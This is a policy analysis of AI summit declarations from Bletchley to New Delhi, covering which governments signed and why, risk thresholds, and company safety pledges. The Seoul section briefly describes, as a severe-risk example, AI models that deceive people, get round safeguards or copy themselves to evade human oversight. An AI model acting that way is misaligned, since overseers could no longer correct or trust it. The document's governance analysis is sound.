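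States can also agree on one danger without having good relations in general. In Henshall (2023), *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared the situation with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War. The comparison helps to show that rivals can cooperate, but the Bletchley Declaration, unlike the treaty, has no binding obligations. The evidence better supports Trager's more modest claim that later summits might be a useful place for cooperation to develop.

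There were also signs of real concern in China. On 26 October several Chinese academics, including the eminent computer scientist Andrew Yao, co-authored a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that the academics might have cleared it with officials first. Drexel was guessing, but if he was right, China's signature on the declaration was part of a broader shift.

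He was much less hopeful about the summit itself. He suggested that taking part in safety discussions could benefit Beijing in other ways, at the very least by buying time for its own AI development. American diplomats had told him that China tends to put its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space debris.

The text of the declaration supports the view that signing required no concessions from China. China could meet all four resolutions without changing its policies, since it already favoured dialogue, research and national rules, and it could pursue them through the United Nations. The special responsibility for frontier systems fell mostly on other countries' companies. Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that Baidu's Ernie Bot still lagged behind ChatGPT, sometimes even in Chinese,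 so on a strict reading of the definition, China may not have had a frontier model at the time. The clauses on human rights and privacy did not constrain China either. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, noted that China was using its advanced computer vision for surveillance at home, "somewhat counter to the values" it signs up to abroad.

Signing also required little of the United States, which did not have to relax its chip controls or add anything to its executive order. That is a reason to be cautious about every signature on the list. China's behaviour afterwards is a better guide to its priorities. On 11 November its ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, published an article in The Times, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduced in *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023). He mentioned the summit, called AI "a double-edged sword" and went through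 the proposals in Xi's initiative. He did not mention catastrophic risk or the declaration his government had agreed to ten days before.

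## The Seoul statements of 2024: severe risk thresholds without China

At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but not on how to recognise a model capable of it. Just before the Seoul summit, a senior South Korean presidential official predicted "noticeable progress" on what the risks are and how to assess them, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). The ministers who met in Seoul on 22 May 2024 made some progress by describing two kinds of dangerous capability and planning to work out thresholds for them. China took part in the meeting but is not among the signatories of their statement.

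Four texts from the summit are easy to confuse:

| Text | Date | Who agreed it | Main subject | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Shared aims for AI governance | None |
| Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration | 21 May | The same leaders | Cooperation between AI safety institutes | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies | Limits that each company sets for itself | One Chinese company joined |
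| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Severe risk, innovation and inclusivity | Attended the session, not on the list |

### Two sessions and two guest lists

The leaders met online, with the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Sunak as co-chairs. The hosts invited the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), Singapore and Australia, along with the heads of the UN, the EU and the OECD. Together with South Korea, these are the ten countries of the Seoul Declaration. The Korea Times reported that the hosts did not invite China to this session. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes the same arrangement at Bletchley, where China's invitation covered only the ministerial meeting. If that is right, China probably never had the chance to join the Bletchley testing statement.

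The Seoul Declaration is short and general. In the text that the UK government published, the leaders treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals, support the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and call for the protection of "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". They refer to a "broad range of risks" from AI but do not use the words "severe" or "catastrophic". The ministers' text, which many more countries signed, contains all the more specific language on danger.

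The annex is more practical and concerns AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study how to make them safer. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders shared an "ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The institutes might exchange information about what models can do, monitor incidents and design tests together. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan already had institutes, South Korea and Canada had announced theirs, and the EU expected its AI Office to do the same work. Duffy and Fendorf (2024) report in *Cyber Week in Review* that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Singapore as another participant.

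The ministers met in person the next day at a research institute in Seoul. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments, the European Commission and the UN as the main participants. That fits the 21 delegations counted in The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*. All 19 governments except China signed. The UK government's list for the whole summit adds Italy, and China is again the only government on it that did not sign.

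Nine of the 27 signatories are therefore missing from the Japanese list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. They could agree without being there because little was left to negotiate. A columnist who attended wrote in The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024) that the agreements were "largely set in stone" before delegates arrived.

### What the ministers meant by a threshold

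A severe risk threshold is a level of capability at a dangerous task. Evaluators would test models, and governments would treat the risk from any model above that level as severe unless safeguards reduced it. If tests showed that a model could coach an amateur through making a nerve agent, it would be over the threshold, but its developer might still be able to release it if filters blocked such requests and withstood attempts to get round them. Computer Weekly's headline about "red lines" therefore overstated what the ministers had in mind, because crossing a threshold would call for safeguards and would not by itself rule out release.

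The ministers agreed to identify thresholds with companies, civil society and academia, and planned to define which capabilities could pose severe risks. They set no firm deadline. The AI Seoul Summit ministers' text states only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, which was held less than nine months later. They did not choose a country or institution to write the first draft, so a government could have kept its commitment just by discussing proposals written by others.

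The criteria for judging a model would have made it hard to set a single threshold. Besides capabilities, they include the model's "propensities" (what it tends to do), how well its safeguards resist attack, how people might misuse it, where it is used and how many people it reaches. The same model could count as a modest risk inside a laboratory and a severe one in a product with a hundred million users.

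The first example of severe risk is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Non-state actors include terrorist groups and lone individuals. The example does not cover a government's own weapons programme, though the ministers also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the treaties that ban such weapons. They did not define "meaningfully". One possible test would be to give one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless substitute for the real task.

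The second example is a model that could evade human oversight, such as by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers referred to a "capability or propensity" to do these things, but only to capability in the weapons example. The difference makes sense because a model that can deceive people is mainly dangerous if it is inclined to, while anyone with bad intentions could misuse a model that can explain how to make a poison. The ministers also wanted more evidence on highly "agentic" models, which carry out long tasks on their own.

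### How much more specific this is than Bletchley

The governments at Bletchley had softened their wording on loss of control. Less than seven months later, 25 of them accepted the Seoul text, which mentions deception and self-replication. However, its examples do not include cyberattacks, which were a special concern at Bletchley.

The Seoul examples indicate roughly what to look for, so an evaluator could start designing tests from them, which was not possible with Bletchley's general acknowledgement of danger. But without an agreed pass mark, two governments could get the same result from the same test on the same model and still disagree about whether the risk was severe.

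The ministers also dropped the word "catastrophic". "Severe" is arguably more useful for setting a threshold. A chemical attack that killed two hundred people would be severe by most standards but well short of what people usually mean by an AI catastrophe. A government that doubts the more extreme scenarios could still want a warning before a model made such an attack easier. However, it is harder to tell from a signature on the Seoul text what a government thinks of the worst outcomes.

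Computer Weekly wrote that the ministers' statement "lacked specificity", and The Guardian's columnist thought the summit's agreements were too vague for anyone to tell who was trying to follow them. Both criticisms are fair to what governments promised to do, but less fair to the descriptions of risk, which were the most detailed that such a large group of governments had yet put in a summit statement.

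The ministers also recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their countries that could pose severe risks. Only ten countries and the EU had accepted something similar in the Bletchley testing statement. In Seoul, all the other Bletchley states except Brazil, China and Ireland agreed to this version too.

Only the first of the statement's three parts covers risk. The other two cover innovation, including a Korean interest in low-power AI chips, and inclusivity, including training for developing countries. Critics thought the wider agenda diluted the focus on risk that had made Bletchley distinctive, and CSIS saw "some merit" in that complaint. The wider agenda also gave countries without a frontier AI company more reason to sign.

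### The companies' pledge

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by companies about their most advanced models. The first 16 companies agreed to them on 21 May, the day before the ministers met. They promised to assess risks at every stage of a model's life, set thresholds for risks they would consider unacceptable, and explain how they would stay within them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those thresholds. Companies that had not published a framework for doing this were to publish one before the French summit.

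In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the companies' thresholds were those "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work out "where risks become severe". On paper, the companies had promised more, because only they attached a consequence to their thresholds.

Nine of the 16 companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French, and Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, also lists one Chinese company and two Gulf organisations:

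- **China:** Zhipu AI, a developer of large language models.
- **United Arab Emirates:** G42, a technology company, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre.

Saudi Arabia signed the ministers' statement, but no Saudi company was in the first group to agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Chinese company Tencent attended the summit but was not in that group either. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list by 7 February 2025.

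The weakness is that each company sets its own limits. Duffy and Fendorf noted that the companies did not specify which extreme risks would make them stop. Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Guardian it was "problematic" for companies to determine what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thought international agreement on where development would become too dangerous was vital. The governments' thresholds could have provided a common standard.

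A company's signature also does not commit its government, though the Chinese authorities do not seem to have minded Zhipu's. *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported it fairly approvingly, and Zhipu's chief executive spoke about it at a Beijing conference in June. In December an industry alliance announced that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, had agreed to a separate set of domestic safety commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) found that these overlapped with international priorities on frontier safety research but had no defined timetable.

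### What became of the state thresholds

Governments had aimed to have proposals ready for the French summit in February 2025, but they did not adopt shared thresholds there, and the Paris statement contains none. It is unclear whether they ever exchanged proposals in private.

There were signs from the start that work on the thresholds might stall. French officials had already told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris, which left less room for technical discussion of severe risk. The Sunak government, which had promoted the thresholds most keenly, lost power in July 2024. The ministers had not made anyone responsible for the draft, so no other government was clearly at fault if the work stalled.

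The companies had the same deadline but an easier task, because each could write its own framework without anyone else's agreement. To set shared thresholds, governments with very different laws and testing capacity would have had to agree on one standard, and most of them had no frontier developer to regulate.

### Why China is not on the ministers' list

According to the UK government, representatives of China's government, academia, civil society and companies attended in person, and China "engaged" in the discussions on AI safety. China did not sign the ministerial statement, as *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024) and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) both reported that day. The official list of signatories does not include China, although the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess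 Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* implies that Chinese representatives signed.

China's reasons for not adopting the ministers' statement are not known. The British government added only that it looked forward to "continued engagement with China on this work". The Japanese ministry's account lists China as a participant but not as an adopter, without comment. The Asia Business Daily's report of the ministers' closing briefing does not mention China. Yang covered the leaders' declaration and the company pledge for China Daily, but not the ministers' statement. An official explanation may exist in Korean or Chinese. *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), a note from the policy consultancy Trivium China, suggests in its headline that the choice was deliberate, which is plausible but is an analyst's interpretation.

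The leaders' session may partly explain why China did not sign the ministers' statement. The statement builds on the priorities "discussed on day 1", when the hosts had left China out of the meeting. Seven months earlier, Beijing had objected to "exclusive groups" in AI, and signing would have meant following an agenda set by something close to one. The leaders' phrase about democratic values is a weaker explanation, because the ministers did not repeat it.

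China might also have objected to the clauses on testing. The ministers planned to share evaluation data and develop testing guidelines through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". China had no national safety institute, but the second phrase would have covered its state laboratories. Closer cooperation on testing would still have been awkward. That same week, according to Duffy and Fendorf, a committee of the US House of Representatives backed a bill, aimed largely at China, to let the government restrict exports of AI systems.

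China may simply have run out of time. The Korea Times reported on 20 May that China had only recently confirmed its attendance, and by then the text was probably almost final. China may also have preferred other forums. In July it held its own ministerial roundtable in Shanghai with more than 30 countries. That September, it also declined to endorse a text on military AI at a different summit in Seoul, as DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported.

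Doubt about the risks is the least convincing explanation for China's missing signature. In March 2024, computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada met in Beijing and proposed five red lines for AI, including deception, autonomous replication and help with developing weapons. The list covers much of what the ministers described in May. In September, a Chinese standards committee published a framework that discusses biological and cyber misuse and loss of control, according to Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, called at the ministers' session for international red lines, continuous testing in every major centre of AI development, and agreed responses for when a model crosses a threshold. He did not speak for the Chinese government, but he asked for more than the ministers had agreed.

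Brazil and Ireland are also missing from the list. The 27 signatories plus these two and China make 30 countries, the number in the summit programme, so these are very likely the three that did not sign. Neither Brazil nor Ireland is on the attendance lists, but that alone cannot explain why they did not sign, since several signatories are not on those lists either. The British and Japanese accounts give no reason for either country. Ireland is unlikely to have had a strong objection, because as an EU member it had a vote on the EU's endorsement of the same text.

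## The Paris Statement of 2025: China signs, the United States and United Kingdom refuse

The AI Action Summit in Paris was much larger than the two summits before it and had a different purpose. Paris had more than 1,000 participants, whereas Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100. According to CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity rather than risk, and France announced more than €109 billion of investment in AI. China signed the resulting text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The statement has no clause on catastrophic risk, so the list of signatories is not evidence that China had started to support AI safety or that the United Kingdom had abandoned it.

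### Six priorities and one named risk

In the English text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, the signatories affirm six priorities:

1. make AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
2. ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
3. help innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
4. encourage uses of AI that benefit workers and bring sustainable growth;
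5. make AI "sustainable for people and the planet";
6. strengthen international cooperation, so that countries coordinate how they govern AI.

Founding members launched a platform for "public interest" AI to support shared data, open tools and technical help for countries that need it. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI and jobs. None of these projects concerns dangerous capabilities.

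The statement addresses safety in one short paragraph near the end. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and "note" the voluntary commitments made there, presumably the companies' pledge at Seoul. They also promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", such as fake videos of politicians. The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the statement. "Questions of safety" appear once more, in a list of subjects for global reflection that also includes gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

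| Subject | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "Severe" risks | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Systems that do not behave as people intended | Models that deceive people or copy themselves | Not mentioned |
| Weapons | Biotechnology is a special concern | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Not mentioned |
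| Cyberattacks | Cybersecurity is a special concern | Not among the examples | Not mentioned |
| Testing of frontier models | Mainly the developers' responsibility | Governments also promote outside evaluation | Not mentioned |

The omissions predate the summit and were not a last-minute concession. Transformer's *Leaked*, published the week before the summit, reported that a draft dated 30 January barely mentioned the risks of AI. The copy that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February is almost identical to the final text. Apart from footnotes and the number of countries, the main change is in a sentence on governance. The draft referred to having "worked towards a mapping" of existing efforts, whereas in the final text the signatories merely take note of discussions in other forums.

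The statement was also in keeping with the main event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Participating organisations held their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

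Experts disagreed about whether this was a failure. The prominent computer scientist Stuart Russell called the statement's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign. But the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, considered the text "a welcome shift away" from the earlier summits' rhetoric about existential threats.

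### What Britain said

On the last day of the summit, Britain went within hours from continuing talks to refusing to sign. The prime minister's spokesperson first said that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests", according to The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025). By late afternoon Downing Street had objected that the text did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it", as quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

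Ministers repeated these objections almost word for word for more than five months. Lord Vallance used them in a written answer on 26 February, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The question also asked whether Britain would suggest amendments, but he mentioned none. On 29 April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked him which words the government had wanted to remove. He offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Hansard's *AI* (2025). In July another minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same two objections in a letter to Lord Effingham, without identifying any passage.

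Both objections describe the text fairly. The signatories promise to "align on-going governance efforts" and avoid duplication, but they list nearly a dozen bodies and initiatives without saying which should do what. On national security, a footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, and there is nothing about terrorists, weapons or cyberattacks. Britain had pressed for language on some of these dangers at the earlier summits. A few days after Paris, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests its interest in security was more than an excuse. However, the government did not say it had wanted a clause on catastrophic risk.

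The official British complaint was about what the text lacked, but three other comments suggest that Britain also disliked something in it, though it is still unclear what. Feryal Clark, the AI minister, told MLex that there were areas of the agreement "that we didn't quite agree with". A British government source complained of specific wording that the United Kingdom could not amend, according to a summary of Reuters' reporting in PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025). The Financial Times, in an article reproduced as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, quoted a person close to the government who found the wording "too restrictive".

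Britain signed two other texts in Paris, joining the summit's Coalition for Sustainable AI and backing a statement on cybersecurity. Twycross cited both as evidence that Britain was still working with its partners. Since Britain joined the coalition, it is unlikely to have objected in principle to the word "sustainable" in the main statement's title.

RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* interpreted Britain's refusal sympathetically, as a possible sign, along with its continued spending on AI safety research, of "willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy". The complaint about national security fits this interpretation quite well, but the objection that the statement was "too restrictive" does not. Nor does Britain's endorsement a year later of the New Delhi Declaration, which, like the Paris Statement, has no clause on catastrophic risk.

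### Whether Britain was following Washington

Many people suspected that Britain had refused because the United States had. Downing Street denied it, saying "This isn't about the US", and a spokesperson claimed not to be aware of "the US reasons or position". The spokesperson's claim is hard to take literally, because Transformer had reported the week before that American officials looked unlikely to sign, and British officials negotiating the same text probably knew at least as much.

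Britain had reasons to stay close to Washington. An unnamed Labour MP told The Guardian that the country had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US". The MP worried that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic might stop giving the British institute access to their latest models, which it needed for much of its work. Trade was another concern, as President Donald Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Britain did not plan to retaliate immediately. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

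The Times went further, writing that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington", in an article reproduced as Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*. It cited no British source. The same article contains some of the best evidence against this claim. On the first day of the summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said that Britain would go ahead with mandatory AI testing that would include American companies, and that it would not soften its online safety rules to please Washington. The US administration was objecting to this sort of policy. Britain also joined the sustainability coalition, which would have been an odd choice if its only aim was to match the American position.

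The official reasons explain why Britain disliked the statement better than why it refused to sign. Britain had itself drafted the Bletchley Declaration, which has little practical detail on governance, and it said it agreed with much of the Paris text. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Governments often sign vague statements that disappoint them because refusing offends the host, but signing this one might have annoyed the United States, a more important ally. The most likely explanation is that Britain wanted to avoid a public split with Washington, and its real doubts about the text made that easy. No named official has confirmed this, and it is impossible to know whether Britain would have signed if the United States had.

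### Vance's speech

The United States gave no official explanation for its refusal, as Al Jazeera's *Paris AI summit* noted. Most accounts rely instead on a speech that Vice President JD Vance gave on 11 February, three weeks after the Trump administration took office. The Biden administration had agreed to both earlier statements.

Vance began by separating himself from the first summit. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said in the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, adding that he had come to talk about opportunity. He thought that conferences on new technology tended to be "too self-conscious, too risk-averse", and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He then set out four principles, which The Times summarised:

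- American AI should remain the world's "gold standard";
- governments should not regulate AI excessively;
- AI should be free from ideological bias;
- nobody should turn American AI into a tool for authoritarian censorship.

Much of the speech was about European law. Vance criticised the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for how it polices "so-called misinformation". He also complained that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, burdened small companies with legal costs. He warned other governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Without naming China, he said partnering with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Zhang Guoqing, a Chinese vice-premier, was sitting a few yards away, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive'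 AI*. Vance left after speaking and missed the group photograph.

The speech is good evidence of the administration's priorities, but it explains less about why the United States refused to sign. The Paris Statement does not mention either of the two European laws, does not contain the word "regulation" and does not ask any government to restrict a company. It also shares much of Vance's enthusiasm for innovation. Vance, in turn, did not reject international rules outright, and called for "international regulatory regimes that foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it".

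### The American objections to the wording

Unnamed officials gave reporters more specific reasons. According to The Times, the administration opposed the language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed to remove it. The French would have found that difficult to accept, because both words are in the statement's title. An official from a signatory country who attended the talks told the Financial Times that language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. The statement's multilateral language includes its sixth priority, on coordinating international governance, a reference to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and reaffirmed support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI.

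These reports are second-hand, but they are probably right in outline because they are consistent with each other and with the administration's wider politics. A source close to the organisers gave Reuters a slightly different reason, saying the refusal was expected because of American resistance to strict regulation. It is unclear whether one phrase was decisive or whether the new administration would have refused any text inherited from negotiations begun under Biden.

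On the first day of the summit, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported that the United States had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI, or the United Nations. If so, Washington did have a view on extreme risk, which was that the text should leave it out. The final statement omits existential risk but covers the other two subjects, so the United States refused a text that already met its demand on existential risk. American pressure may not have caused the omission, since the draft of 30 January already contained little on risk.

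Britain asked for more on national security and more practical detail about governance, while the United States reportedly wanted less about inclusion, the environment and the UN. A redraft that satisfied one government might therefore not have satisfied the other. CSIS concluded that the two had refused "for very different reasons", and the Law Gazette, a magazine for British lawyers, called the reasons apparently "contrary". The statement contained no warning about catastrophic harm, so neither government was rejecting one.

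Their later behaviour also differs. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that the country was working through the AI summits, the G7 and the United Nations. At the G7 summit in France that month, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). This suggests that in Paris the United States objected less to international coordination than to coordination led by others, though its policy may have changed in the intervening sixteen months.

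### Why China signed

*US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported that China's signature surprised some observers. They may have been thinking of Seoul, where China had joined the ministers' meeting without signing. But the Paris text was much closer to China's position than either earlier declaration.

Chinese officials spoke about the summit in fairly general terms. Zhang said that China was willing to work with other countries on AI security and to build a "community with a shared future for mankind", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. The state newspaper China Daily (2025) gave a better idea of what Beijing liked. Its report on the signing began with the summit's "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach", then turned to digital divides and the Sustainable Development Goals, and put access to AI first among the priorities. Neither Zhang's remarks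 nor this part of the coverage directly explains why China signed, so the better guide is how well the text matches China's requests since 2023.

| Paris Statement | China's position in 2023 |
|---|---|
| "Need and urgency" to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build AI capacity | All countries have equal rights to develop and use AI |
| Support for a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI | A UN institution to govern AI |
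| A focus on open AI models | Countries should share AI on open-source terms |
| Open models should comply with each country's own framework | Equal rights whatever a country's social system |

The passage on open models was especially convenient for China. The previous month, the Chinese company DeepSeek had made a new reasoning model freely available, and shares in the American chip company Nvidia had fallen by 17%. Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported that China promotes open-source AI on the grounds that easy access will spread the benefits around the world. Dozens of governments endorsed a similar idea in Paris when a Chinese company had just become its best-known example. The signatories also looked forward to the 2025 World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai.

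Two likely obstacles to China's signing at Seoul were absent in Paris. The Seoul hosts had left China out of the leaders' session, but in Paris a Chinese vice-premier joined the other leaders. The Paris text also has no clause on sharing test results or developing joint testing guidelines. Some of its wording was less comfortable for China, notably the call for AI to be "human rights based", but China had accepted language on human rights at Bletchley, and nothing in the Paris Statement would have required it to change how it uses AI at home.

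China may also have benefited diplomatically from signing. The American refusal was widely expected, so Beijing could anticipate looking cooperative beside Washington, and Vance's speech probably strengthened that impression. This is an inference from the circumstances, and China would have had good reason to sign the same text even if the United States had signed.

China's signature in Paris is therefore no evidence of how it views catastrophic risk. Better evidence comes from CSIS, which reported that China had announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, though it works differently from the British and American ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that the body's experts were in Paris calling for cooperation on reducing the risks. Some of them may well have wanted a stronger text than the one their government signed.

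### Israel, the Philippines and Türkiye

Israel, the Philippines and Türkiye had agreed to both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but none is on the Paris list of 11 February. Most news reports did not mention this because they focused on the United States and the United Kingdom.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is an exception. He wrote that more than one participant in the Bletchley process, besides the United States and the United Kingdom, had "refused to sign" by the end of the second day. He did not name them, but the only candidates among the original Bletchley states are these three and Saudi Arabia. If he was right, at least two of the four decided not to sign. But "refused" is his word, and the governments may just not have finished clearing the text. None of the three is known to have joined after the summit.

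It is unclear why any of them stayed off the list. They may have been following the United States. Israel and the Philippines both depend heavily on American military support, and both, like the United States, are on every list except the Paris one. But Japan, South Korea and Australia are also close American allies, and all three signed. This explanation fits Türkiye less well, because it also did not endorse the New Delhi Declaration, which the United States did. With only four lists to compare, the match between the United States, Israel and the Philippines could easily be a coincidence.

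Alternatively, each government may have disliked something different in the text. The statement covers many subjects, from humanitarian law to market concentration, so it is easy to find a phrase that a particular government might have opposed, but this is guesswork without a statement from that government. A clause on catastrophic risk can be ruled out as the reason the three stayed away. They had accepted "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley and severe risk thresholds in Seoul, and the Paris statement, the first text they did not sign, mentions neither.

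## The New Delhi Declaration of 2026: ninety states on a text without catastrophic risk

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris Statement, but a year later both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China. It is the only summit declaration since Bletchley that both the United States and China have endorsed, though the two texts have very little in common. Governments at Bletchley warned of catastrophic harm. The New Delhi text is about spreading AI and its benefits, and the closest it comes to a warning is a reference to "potential security aspects". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the summits as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI to AI's "real-world impact".

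### Seven pillars, mostly noted

India organised the summit around seven pillars, which it also called chakras. Each has a short section in the Declaration, and in most of these sections governments agree that a subject is important, then acknowledge a related project.

| Pillar | What governments consider important | Project | Verb for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Affordable access to AI for every country | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note" |
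| Economic Growth and Social Good | Wide adoption, including of open-source applications | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses | "take note" |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Secure, trustworthy and robust systems | Trusted AI Commons, a platform for tools and benchmarks | "recognize" |
| Science | Access to AI research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note" |
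| Access for Social Empowerment | Collaboration to help people use AI | A platform for exchanging knowledge | "take note" |
| Human Capital | Skills, education and retraining | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | "take note" |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Energy-efficient systems | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | "recognize" and "take note" |

In diplomatic usage, to "take note" of something is to acknowledge that it exists. At the United Nations, the phrase implies neither approval nor disapproval. Taking note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI therefore did not mean adopting it. "Recognize" is slightly more favorable, but governments use it in the declaration mainly to agree that a subject is important.

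The declaration also makes clear that its projects are not obligations. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a text of under a thousand words, including three times in the phrase "voluntary and non-binding". The Trusted AI Commons and its accompanying guidance note are both voluntary.

The New Delhi Declaration does not use the word "resolve", which was the closest thing to a promise in the Bletchley Declaration. Governments undertake to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, while respecting national sovereignty, and they "remain committed" to their shared aspirations. The declaration sets no deadline and no task for the next summit, whereas the ministers in Seoul had aimed to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for Paris.

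The wording is weak even on the subjects India cared about most. Fortune pointed out that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and that the Declaration does not address this concentration. Governments agree that access to AI resources should be more affordable, but the text does not identify who will supply or pay for the chips.

### Four missing words and one passage on security

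The official text of the New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, does not contain the words "safe", "risk", "frontier" or "catastrophic", even within longer words such as "safety" or "safeguard". The Bletchley Declaration contains all four. The Paris Statement said little about danger, but it called for AI to be "safe" and mentioned risks to information integrity. The New Delhi text also lacks the words "harm", "misuse" and "weapon".

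The only passage on security is in the third pillar. In it, governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits" and note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise the importance of "security in AI systems", of technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry, and of "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

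"Security in AI systems" most naturally means protecting the systems themselves, for instance by stopping a thief from copying a model. "Potential security aspects" is vague enough to include a model that helps someone make a weapon, but the passage has no examples, so each government could read it as it liked. The Trusted AI Commons could collect tests for dangerous capabilities, but the Declaration does not require it to.

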